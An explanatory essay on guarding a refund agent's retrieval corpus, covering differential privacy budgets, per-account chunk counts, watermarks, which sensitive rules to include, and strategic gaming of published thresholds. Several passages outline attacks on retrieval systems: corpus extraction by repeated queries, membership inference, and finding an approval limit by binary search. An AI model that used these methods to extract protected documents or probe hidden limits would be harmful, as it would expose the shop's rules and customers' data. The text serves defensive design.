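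This works for facts that many records share, but not for a rule in a single document. Suppose the $200 limit appears in only one procedure, and a model without that procedure would answer "$200" 1% of the time. At ε = 1, the system can give that answer at most about 2.7% of the time when the procedure is in the corpus. A fraudster would learn very little, but so would a reviewer who needs the limit. Raising ε to 10 would let the system answer correctly, but the guarantee would no longer protect the procedure.

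The guarantee also doesn't protect a secret that appears in many cases. If hundreds of past cases contain the words "approved, under the $200 limit", removing any one of them barely changes the system's answers, so the system can reveal the limit without violating the guarantee. To keep the limit secret, the shop would have to remove it from the cases.

### What counts as a record, and how budgets add up

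*From One Query to Many* (Zhang, 2026) compares five differentially private systems and finds that all of them protect documents, not people. The guarantee is weaker for a person with several documents, because the general bound on ε is multiplied by the number of documents. In a system with ε = 10, a patient with 20 records has a bound of 200. Overlapping chunks also weaken the guarantee if the system treats each chunk as a record, so the bound doubles for a sentence that appears in two chunks.

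Repeated questions also weaken the guarantee. Under basic composition, the budgets for separate answers add up, so 200 queries at ε = 0.1 give

200 × 0.1 = 20

Each answer can be at most 1.1 times as likely with a record as without it, but a particular set of 200 answers can be e²⁰, or about 485 million, times as likely. A tighter formula, advanced composition, lowers the total ε from 20 to about 9.5 if the company accepts a one-in-a-million chance that the guarantee fails. Zhang notes that this formula stops helping once each answer uses an ε of about 0.69 or more, and published systems usually use more. *ScoreShield* (2026) gives the example of 100 queries at about ε = 10 each, which add up to about 1,000.

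Some systems avoid this growth by giving each document a privacy budget. *Private-RAG* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes one such system, MURAG, in which a query uses up the budget only of the documents that match it well enough. The system stops using a document when its budget runs out, so the total ε depends on how often each document may contribute, not on the number of queries.

The main tests allowed each document to contribute to only one query. That works for unrelated trivia questions, where most documents are relevant once or twice, but it would work badly for a support agent, because customers ask the same things every day. Zhang calculates that if 1% of queries draw on a document, it has an even chance of being used up after about 70 queries. If a quarter of queries do, it takes fewer than three. An attacker could also use up popular documents on purpose. Wu and colleagues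 suggest reusing earlier answers, which causes no further privacy loss but helps only if the new question resembles an old one.

Another option is to create an artificial corpus once, under a fixed privacy budget, and answer every question from it. The guarantee then holds for any number of queries, as long as the system never goes back to the original documents. But any information lost in creating the artificial corpus can't be recovered from it, and the company has to use more of its privacy budget to reflect changes in the real documents. This may be acceptable for general patterns in past cases, but it is a poor way to store refund rules.

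### How useful the private answers are

*Only Pay What You Must Spend* (Sun, Tian and colleagues, 2026) reports better results with a system called SparsePay-RAG. The system sorts the documents into topics and searches only the topics closest to the query. The model uses the retrieved documents only for words it predicts with low confidence. For those words, it averages the documents' influence, limits how much any one document can contribute, and chooses the word partly at random.

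The table shows the share of questions that each model answered correctly, using Wikipedia as the private corpus.

| Model and questions | No retrieval | ε = 1 | ε = 10 | Ordinary retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-1.3B, Natural Questions | 31% | 40% | 51% | 60% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, Natural Questions | 79% | 83% | 85% | 85% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, TriviaQA | 92% | 94% | 94% | 97% |

At ε = 10, the smaller model kept about two-thirds of the benefit of retrieval. Llama kept all of it on one set of questions, but retrieval had added only six points there to begin with. Each set contained 100 questions, so a two-point difference is two questions.

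The choice of corpus also favours the method. Llama can often answer these questions without the private documents because its training data covered most of the answers, whereas no model's training data covers a shop's internal refund rules. SparsePay-RAG also lets each topic contribute to at most five queries. The 100 test questions never reached that limit, but a busy shop could reach it in a morning on a topic such as cracked kettles.

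Both systems reduced the Interrogation Attack to near chance. SparsePay-RAG lowered its AUC from 0.717 to 0.503 at ε = 1, and MURAG from about 0.6 to about 0.5 at ε = 10. But Zhang points out that a guarantee of ε = 10 would allow an AUC as high as 0.99995. The MURAG result is therefore evidence about only one attack on one corpus, and a better attack could succeed without violating the guarantee.

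The guarantee covers only the outputs that the researchers included in their analysis. If the interface also shows users the source documents, the guarantee fails, because a document can appear only if it is in the corpus. Zhang shows that the guarantee could hold only if the probability of displaying any identifiable document were at most δ. The shop would also have to include the agent's refund decisions in the analysis, since they can depend on a private rule as much as the wording of an answer does.

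### Counting what each user has seen

A simpler way to deal with repeated queries is to count how much each account has received. If R₁, …, Rₜ are the sets of restricted chunks that the search tool has returned for an account's t queries, the account's exposure is

|R₁ ∪ R₂ ∪ … ∪ Rₜ|

The tool should count every chunk it gives the agent, because a paraphrase may reveal a chunk without quoting it. Repeated chunks count once. The count overstates what the user has learned when, for example, the agent reads five chunks and uses one.

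Honest heavy users make it difficult to set a strict limit. A reviewer who handles 40 refunds a day, at 20 chunks each, could receive up to 800 chunks, though many would be repeats and the number of distinct chunks would usually be lower. But if the shop allowed 800 a day to avoid interrupting anyone, a thief could copy all 10,000 chunks in 13 working days. ToolSiphon uncovered only about twice as many records as the most productive set of ordinary questions, which suggests that a limit high enough for the busiest honest users would only slow a thief.

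The shop could instead base the limit on the reviewer's workload. For example, the search tool could allow 30 chunks for each open claim assigned to the reviewer, with a supervisor's approval for more. Copying the corpus would then take at least 334 claims, which the thief couldn't create at will. A reviewer with an unusually complicated case would have to wait for approval, but that would be much less disruptive than refusing every heavy user.

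Multiple accounts weaken this kind of limit, just as they weaken a cumulative limit on refunds. The problem is serious for a public chatbot with free registration, but minor for staff accounts issued by the company. MURAG's budgets are set per document, so a new account doesn't reset them, but one user can use up a document's budget for everyone else.

Counting the different chunks retrieved can reveal an attempt to copy the corpus, but it may miss membership inference, which retrieves the same document repeatedly. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that when a session keeps returning to one document, the model could give shorter, more abstract answers and leave out rare details. The idea is untested, and they describe it as an incomplete solution. An honest customer of the shop who asked five questions about the same return would also get these less detailed answers.

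None of these counts protects a fact that a user can learn with one question. The $200 limit is in a single chunk, and any threshold that lets people do their jobs has to allow far more than one.

### Planted documents and watermarks

If someone copies the corpus, the owner may still be able to prove it. One type of watermark rewrites documents so that they use certain words slightly more often than chance. Another plants distinctive facts so that the owner can later test a suspected copy for them, as *SentinelRAG* does with invented subjects. CanaryRAG's markers exist only while the model answers a query, and they can be used to stop the answer rather than to prove copying afterward.

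Paraphrasing removes most watermarks that depend on word choice. In SentinelRAG's tests, it lowered the signal of one such method, WARD, from 3.40 standard deviations to −0.44. Planted facts survived much better. On a medical collection with 50 planted documents, the suspected system repeated the invented facts in 47 cases before paraphrasing and 45 after. In the worst case, paraphrasing reduced the count from 39 to 26, still far too many to be a coincidence.

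A few questions are usually enough. The test assumes that a system without the collection will appear to confirm an invented fact 2% of the time, which is twice the highest rate in the experiments. The probability of at least two confirmations in four questions is then

1 − 0.98⁴ − 4 × 0.02 × 0.98³ ≈ 0.0023

or about 0.2%. With four questions, SentinelRAG identified more than 99% of the systems that had indexed the collection. An earlier method that invents relations between real things, RAG-WM, had false confirmation rates of up to 29%, so it needed more questions.

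These results assume that the thief has the whole collection, perhaps from a leaked file. Someone who copies it by asking questions may never retrieve the planted documents, because the method is designed to make them unlikely to match real queries. In SentinelRAG's tests on a web-search collection, only one of the 50 planted documents appeared in the top five results for any of the ordinary queries. In tests on a smaller medical collection, 39 appeared.

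In a large corpus where honest users almost never retrieve planted documents, retrieving several could also be a reason to investigate an account. The same check would constantly flag honest users in a small corpus like the medical one.

Invented entries need more care in an agent's corpus than in a library of articles, because the agent acts on what it reads. An invented refund rule could lead the shop's agent to approve a false claim. An invented past case about a product the shop has never sold would be safer, since no real order could match it.

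Proof of copying is useful against a competitor who launches an assistant the owner can question. But a fraudster who has copied the shop's refund procedures has no reason to put them online, so the shop would have nothing to test. *Making Theft Useless* (2026) points out that watermarks cannot prevent private use of a stolen corpus. Its own method adulterates a knowledge graph so that a stolen copy is of little use.

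## How much should the corpus contain?

No access control or output limit stops a permitted user from learning a single fact that the agent needs for its work. The company can still decide whether that fact should be in the corpus at all. A document is worth including if the extra requests the agent gets right are worth more than the extra harm that comes with it. For one month, its net value is

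V = n(g·v − a·ℓ) − h

where n is the number of requests, g is the rise in the share the agent resolves correctly, and v is the value of each extra correct resolution. On the cost side, a is the rise in the share of requests that are successful abuse, and ℓ is the average loss from each. The last term, h, is the expected harm from disclosure alone, such as a leak of customers' details.

These quantities vary a lot between the refund shop's documents.

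| Part of the corpus | What the agent gains | What disclosure costs |
|---|---|---|
| Public refund policy | It can apply and explain the basic rules | Nothing, since the policy is on the website |
| Approval limits | It knows which claims to pass to staff | A lot if nothing else caps a customer's total |
| Exception rules | It can settle unusual cases | Most where the shop can't check the customer's reason |
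| Past cases | It has precedents for unclear cases | Harm to the customers in them, even without fraud |
| Action format | It can make a valid tool call | Little, unless an adversary can plant text |

### A worked example

Suppose the shop is deciding whether to add its internal exception rules to the corpus, such as accepting a late return from someone who was in hospital. The agent handles 10,000 requests a month. All the figures here are invented.

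With the rules, correct resolutions rise from 80% to 86%. That is 600 more a month, worth $4,800 at $8 each. Successful abuse rises from 0.2% of requests to 0.5%, which is 30 more cases a month and costs $4,500 at $150 each. The rules contain no personal details, so h is zero and the shop gains $300 a month.

A small change in any of the estimates can reverse the choice.

| Change to the estimates | Gain | Added loss | Net |
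|---|---|---|---|
| None | $4,800 | $4,500 | +$300 |
| Correct resolutions rise to 85%, not 86% | $4,000 | $4,500 | −$500 |
| Each correct resolution is worth $7, not $8 | $4,200 | $4,500 | −$300 |
| Abuse rises to 0.55%, not 0.5% | $4,800 | $5,250 | −$450 |
| Abuse rises to 0.4%, not 0.5% | $4,800 | $3,000 | +$1,800 |

A trial would not settle the matter quickly. If the shop ran the agent on 10,000 requests with the rules and 10,000 without, and got the results above, the 95% margin of error on the net value would be about ±$2,600. Most of that uncertainty comes from the abuse estimate, which is based on only 70 cases. The trial would also miss any abuse that nobody detected, and fraudsters might need longer than a month to learn the rules.

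Disclosure doesn't cause all of the added abuse, either. An agent whose corpus includes the hospital exception will grant it to anyone with the right story, including people who guessed. If guessers account for 20 of the 30 extra cases, keeping the exception perfectly secret would save the shop only $1,500. Asking for a hospital letter would work against both guessers and informed fraudsters.

### How much documents help

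The most direct way to test what a policy adds is to remove it. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) did this by deleting the policy from the agent's instructions while leaving all its tools in place. The table shows the share of customer-service tasks each agent completed.

| Model | Retail, with policy | Retail, without | Airline, with policy | Airline, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 61.2% | 56.8% | 33.2% | 10.8% |
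| GPT-3.5 | 20.0% | 14.5% | 10.8% | 9.6% |

Without the rules, GPT-4o lost only 4.4 points in retail but two-thirds of its successes on the airline tasks. Yao and colleagues attribute the difference to the retail rules being close to common sense, while the airline rules are harder to guess. For example, the airline's baggage allowance depends on both membership tier and cabin class. GPT-3.5 lost little on the airline tasks, probably because it could hardly apply the rules even when it had them. A document therefore helps most when its rules are hard to guess and the model is good enough to use them.

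The retail result is also weak evidence that a policy is dispensable. There were 115 retail tasks, so 4.4 points is about five tasks. The tools enforced some rules whether or not the agent had read the policy, such as by rejecting a payment method that wasn't in the customer's profile.

In the imaginary bank, where the documents also contain the names of most tools, agents without the corpus could do almost nothing. Better selection of documents helped some models much more than others. Claude Opus 4.5 passed 24.7% of tasks with its best search method and 39.7% when Shi and colleagues gave it exactly the right documents. GPT-5.2's pass rate rose only from 25.5% to 32.7%.

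A company can also improve an agent's results without adding any information. In *CTIFoundry*, Cheng, Li and colleagues (2026) reorganised a public collection of 321 cybersecurity report summaries and four reference databases of software flaws and attack methods. The databases already contained official cross-references, such as the type of weakness behind a particular flaw, but only as text inside each record. The researchers turned these into links that an agent could follow, merged the different names that security firms use for the same hacking group, and wrote three short guides to investigating.

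The comparison agent used the same agent program, model and step limit, but searched the original files with ordinary shell commands. The score is F1, which combines the share of the agent's answers that are right with the share of the right answers it finds. A judge model instead scored three summary-writing tasks.

| Version, with GPT-5.4 | Average score over nine tasks |
|---|---|
| Original files | 0.610 |
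| Original files and guides | 0.672 |
| Restructured corpus | 0.746 |
| Restructured corpus and guides | 0.829 |

With both changes, the score of a much smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5, rose from 0.470 to 0.745, higher than GPT-5.4's score on the original files. Haiku also used 5.1 tool calls per question instead of 12.3. The gains were largest where an official link gave the answer, and on one such task GPT-5.4 went from 0.317 to a perfect score. On a summary task with no such links to recover, GPT-5.4's score barely changed (0.804 to 0.802).

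These results suggest that a company should try organising the documents it has before adding more sensitive ones. But the links would probably also help a thief with access find documents they had missed. Cheng and colleagues had no reason to measure this, since their corpus was public.

### Playbooks for security agents

Security teams keep playbooks, written procedures for investigating and stopping attacks. The evidence that they help agents is mostly positive but uneven.

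*SkillsBench* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026), the largest test, compared how 18 combinations of model and agent software performed on 87 tasks with and without skills written by people. These skills raised the average pass rate from 33.9% to 50.5% overall, and from 29.5% to 48.4% on the seven cybersecurity tasks. The pass rate rose from zero to 81.5% on one intrusion-detection task but fell by 7.4 points on another security task. Skills that the agents wrote for themselves lowered the pass rate in all three combinations tested.

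Records of past responses can make an agent safer as well as more effective. *STAIR* (2026) describes an agent that repairs computer systems after an attack. The agent retrieves up to three actions that worked in similar situations and three that caused harm. In one example, a record included a warning not to stop an attack on a website by shutting the website down. When the researchers removed these records, the recovery score fell from 0.91 to 0.79 and the score for damage to legitimate services rose from zero to 0.30. The test covered 14 incidents, with ten runs of each.

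The order of steps in a playbook may matter as much as the steps themselves. In a controlled test of IT incidents, *Incident Memory* (2026) reports an average resolution time of 39.1 minutes with no playbook and 37.0 minutes with a fixed one. Playbooks that kept the order of steps from past cases cut the average to 16.7 minutes. The fixed playbook often had plausible steps in the wrong order.

Other studies found less benefit from retrieval and written guidance. In *Incident Response Planning Using a Lightweight Large Language Model with Reduced Hallucination* (2025), removing retrieval raised average recovery time from 13 to about 15, while removing the planning component raised it to 21. *When Skills Don't Help* (2026) reports that written guidance did not help an agent in 180 runs on 15 hacking challenges, in which only the guidance varied. The agent's tools strictly checked the format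 of every call, which may have provided some of the same help as a written procedure.

For a defender, the risk of disclosure is that an attacker who reads the playbook could learn which actions trigger an investigation and what the agent will do next. None of these experiments tested such an attacker, so they measure only g in the formula.

*Poisoned Playbooks* (Park, Choi and Nam, 2026) describes a similar tradeoff in defending against false documents. Restricting an agent to trusted sources makes it harder to mislead but less useful against new vulnerabilities, for which few trusted sources exist.

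### Where more text stops helping

Many playbooks are longer than an agent needs. *Hallucination-Resistant Security Planning with a Large Language Model* (2026) notes that they often exceed 40 pages and consist largely of general principles, whereas its own system writes response plans of two or three pages.

In SkillsBench, compact skills raised pass rates by 19.0 points, standard-length skills by 21.5, detailed skills by 14.5, and comprehensive documentation by only 0.7. Tasks with four or more skills also gained less than tasks with one to three. These comparisons are between different tasks, and harder tasks may have had longer documents, so length may not explain the whole drop.

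*Sentry* (Ji, Lu and colleagues, 2026) provides a better-controlled comparison. Its system monitors an agent for signs of trouble, such as repeating the same search, and then retrieves up to five lessons about that kind of failure. On a simulated shopping site, the average reward was 0.251 without lessons and 0.364 with lessons retrieved only after a matching failure. When the full set of lessons was also kept in the agent's context, the reward fell to 0.296. The extra text was accurate and sometimes useful, but the agent had to decide at every step whether each lesson applied. These tests used a small, 9-billion-parameter model, and the extra text may hurt stronger models less.

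Retrieving more chunks also has limits. Ji and colleagues found that three or ten lessons worked slightly worse than five. Shi and colleagues tried different values of k in the imaginary bank and found no significant improvement over ten documents. Some results may also be irrelevant. In *A Self-Defining Operator for Distributed Applications* (2026), embedding search returned five playbooks for every incident in a set where none applied. A similarity cut-off could remove some of these but also exclude useful documents for other queries.

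Text that does not improve the agent's work adds a risk of exposure without any benefit. Old versions of procedures, duplicate cases and general background are therefore the easiest documents to justify removing.

### Five ways to handle a sensitive document

Adding a document in full and leaving it out are not the only choices.

| Option | What the agent can still do | What an outsider can still learn | Best suited to |
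|---|---|---|---|
| Omit it | Pass the case to staff | Only what staff decisions reveal | Outdated or rarely used documents |
| Generalise it | Follow the broad pattern | The general version | Past cases |
| Serve it only to some roles | Help staff with the full text | What a dishonest member of staff passes on | Guidance for reviewers |
| Retrieve it at the step that needs it | Use the full text when it applies | The text, if they can reach that step | Long procedures with many branches |
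| Move the rule into code | Act on a decision | The rule's boundaries, by making repeated requests | Exact limits and calculations |

Generalising works well for past cases because most of the harm comes from details the agent doesn't need. Suppose a leak of all 9,000 cases would cost the shop $50 per case, or $450,000, and has a 2% chance of happening each year. The expected loss is $9,000 a year. Removing names, photographs and order numbers would eliminate most of that loss, and the agent could still look up how staff classified a dead speaker. Generalising an approval limit works less well, because an agent told to "approve small refunds" has to guess what counts as small.

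Retrieving a rule only when needed keeps it out of most conversations, and the Sentry results suggest it can also improve the agent's work. But a customer may be able to trigger retrieval of the rule by claiming to have been in hospital. The shop can make this harder by having the tool return the rule only after checking, for example, that the order exists and is more than 30 days old.

Restricting exceptions to staff takes staff time. If each of the 600 additional cases took $5 of a reviewer's time, reviews would cost $3,000 a month. The shop would keep $1,800 of the $4,800 gain, minus any losses from abuse that got past the reviewers. That is still better than the $300 from giving the agent the full rules.

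Moving the rule into code could be better still. Suppose it preserves five of the six points of improvement, worth $4,000, and halves the added abuse to $2,250. The net gain would then be $1,750, with no routine staff time. Code suits the $200 limit because the software can look up the number, but it is much less suited to deciding whether a customer's excuse is reasonable. If the agent makes that judgment and passes the code a yes or a no, a persuasive liar can still get the refund.

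### Finding a limit from yes/no answers

A rule in code cannot leak as text, but an attacker can still infer it from its decisions. Suppose the shop's limit is a whole number of dollars from $1 to $1,000, and a service answers only "approved" or "needs review". An attacker first tries $501. If that is approved, the limit is at least $501, and if it needs review, the limit is at most $500, so 500 possibilities remain either way. The attacker can find the exact limit in at most ten tries in total by testing the middle of the remaining range each time.

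Ten answers are therefore enough, because 2¹⁰ = 1,024 is more than 1,000. In general, finding one of M possible limits takes log₂ M questions, rounded up, so a range a thousand times wider needs only about ten more.

The difficulty of asking each question matters more than the number of questions. If the agent will say whether a hypothetical refund would need review, an attacker can find the limit in one conversation without buying anything. The service should accept only real order numbers and take the price from the order database. The attacker would then need a suitable purchase for each test, and each false claim would leave a record.

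A rate limit slows the search but doesn't prevent it. At one claim per account per week, someone with one account needs ten weeks, and someone with nine accounts needs three. In the first week, they can test nine amounts at once, from $101, $201 and so on up to $901, which narrows the limit to a range of 100 values. The second week narrows it to ten values, and the third to one.

### When people adapt to the rules

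Researchers use the term strategic classification for this problem, in which people who know how a decision-maker will judge them change what they present. *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo, Papadimitriou and Wootters, 2016) set out the standard model. The decision-maker publishes a rule, and each person then changes their details if they would gain more than they lose by doing so. The decision-maker therefore tries to choose the rule that gives the best decisions after everyone has adapted.

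Suppose the shop wants to accept late returns from loyal customers, which it defines as those with at least ten past orders. If the exception is worth $22 and a token order costs $4, someone with five orders may spend $20 on five more to qualify. The shop can raise the requirement to 15, so that only people who started with at least ten can profitably reach it. But a loyal customer with ten orders must now place five token orders or lose the benefit. Milli, Miller, Dragan and Hardt studied this burden on honest people in *The Social Cost of Strategic Classification* (2019).

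In the model, rules are much safer to publish when their conditions are hard to fake. A long purchase history is expensive to fake, but anyone can meet a $200 limit by asking for $200 instead of $201. Making the limit cumulative makes it safer to publish because claimants no longer gain by splitting a claim.

Changing the threshold helps less than it might seem to. If the shop picks a new limit at random each month, anywhere between $150 and $250, a fraudster who asks for $200 passes half the time, but one who asks for $150 always passes. This lowers the most profitable false claim from $200 to $150, but an honest customer with a $200 claim gets different treatment in different months. A fixed limit of $150 would restrict the fraudster just as much and be easier to explain, but staff would have to review about twice as many claims between $150 and $250.

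Random review doesn't depend on hiding the rule. Suppose a fraudster gains G from a false claim that nobody reviews and loses F if a review catches it. With a probability r of review and a probability d that the reviewer spots the fraud, the claim is unprofitable on average when

F > G(1 − rd) / rd

If staff review one small claim in twenty and always spot fraud, a $200 false claim is unprofitable only if getting caught costs more than $3,800. Refusing the refund and closing a free account costs the fraudster far less than that. Random review works better against repeat offenders, because someone who files 14 false claims has about a 51% chance of at least one review. Closing accounts therefore limits how much each fraudster can take, provided they can't easily open new ones.

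Random review can also be expensive. In the worked example, reviewing 500 of the 10,000 monthly requests at $5 each would cost $2,500. At an abuse rate of 0.5%, the shop would find only two or three cases and save less than $400 directly, so much of the value would have to come from deterrence. The reviews would also help the shop estimate its abuse rate, which it needs to decide whether to include the exception rules. But at two or three cases a month, a reliable estimate would take many months.

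### The case for disclosure

Honest people also need to know the rules, but the calculation so far counts every disclosure as a harm. Yao and colleagues describe a simulated customer who wanted to exchange two items from one order. The policy allowed only one exchange per order, so after the agent exchanged the first item, the customer could no longer exchange the other. A customer who knew the rule could have asked for both at once.

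Secrecy can also make decisions less accurate. In *Strategic Classification in the Dark* (2021), Ghalme, Nair and colleagues studied people who have to guess a hidden rule from examples. Some people adapt to a rule they have guessed wrong, and the researchers identified conditions under which the decision-maker then makes more mistakes than with a published rule. At the shop, an honest customer who doesn't know that a hospital letter is required may send a photograph of the parcel instead and be refused.

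Hiding a rule can also hide errors in it. If someone types $20 instead of $200 into the approval code, customers will face unexplained delays but can't identify the mistake. The agent may not detect it either, since it receives only "needs review". Moving a rule into code therefore makes testing and outside inspection more important.

European courts have not accepted the risk of gaming as a justification for complete secrecy. In 2020, a court in The Hague stopped the Dutch government from using SyRI, a system for identifying people likely to commit benefit fraud. The government had kept the risk model secret, partly because people might change their behaviour if they knew how it worked. The court found the system was not transparent or verifiable enough to justify its intrusion into private life.

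In 2025, the EU's Court of Justice held that a woman who was refused a mobile phone contract after an automated credit check was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data. If a company believes that the explanation would reveal a trade secret, it must give the information to a regulator or court, which decides how much to disclose. The right covers automated decisions with legal or similarly significant effects, so a dispute over a $140 pair of headphones may fall outside it.

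A company can give different people different amounts of detail. Customers need to know who qualifies, what evidence to send and how to appeal. Someone whose claim fails needs to know why it failed. An auditor needs the complete rules, their past versions and a sample of decisions, including approvals, to check whether the system treats similar people alike. None of them needs to know in advance which claims the company will pick for random review.

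Explaining individual decisions does reveal the rules faster. A customer who reads "We sent your claim to staff because it exceeds $200" learns from one answer what would otherwise take ten answers to work out. If the shop also has a cumulative limit, this does it little harm. For an exception that depends on the customer's word, the shop could publish the exception and state that it requires evidence. If no reasonable evidence exists, the shop could tell customers that staff consider unusual circumstances and let them ask.
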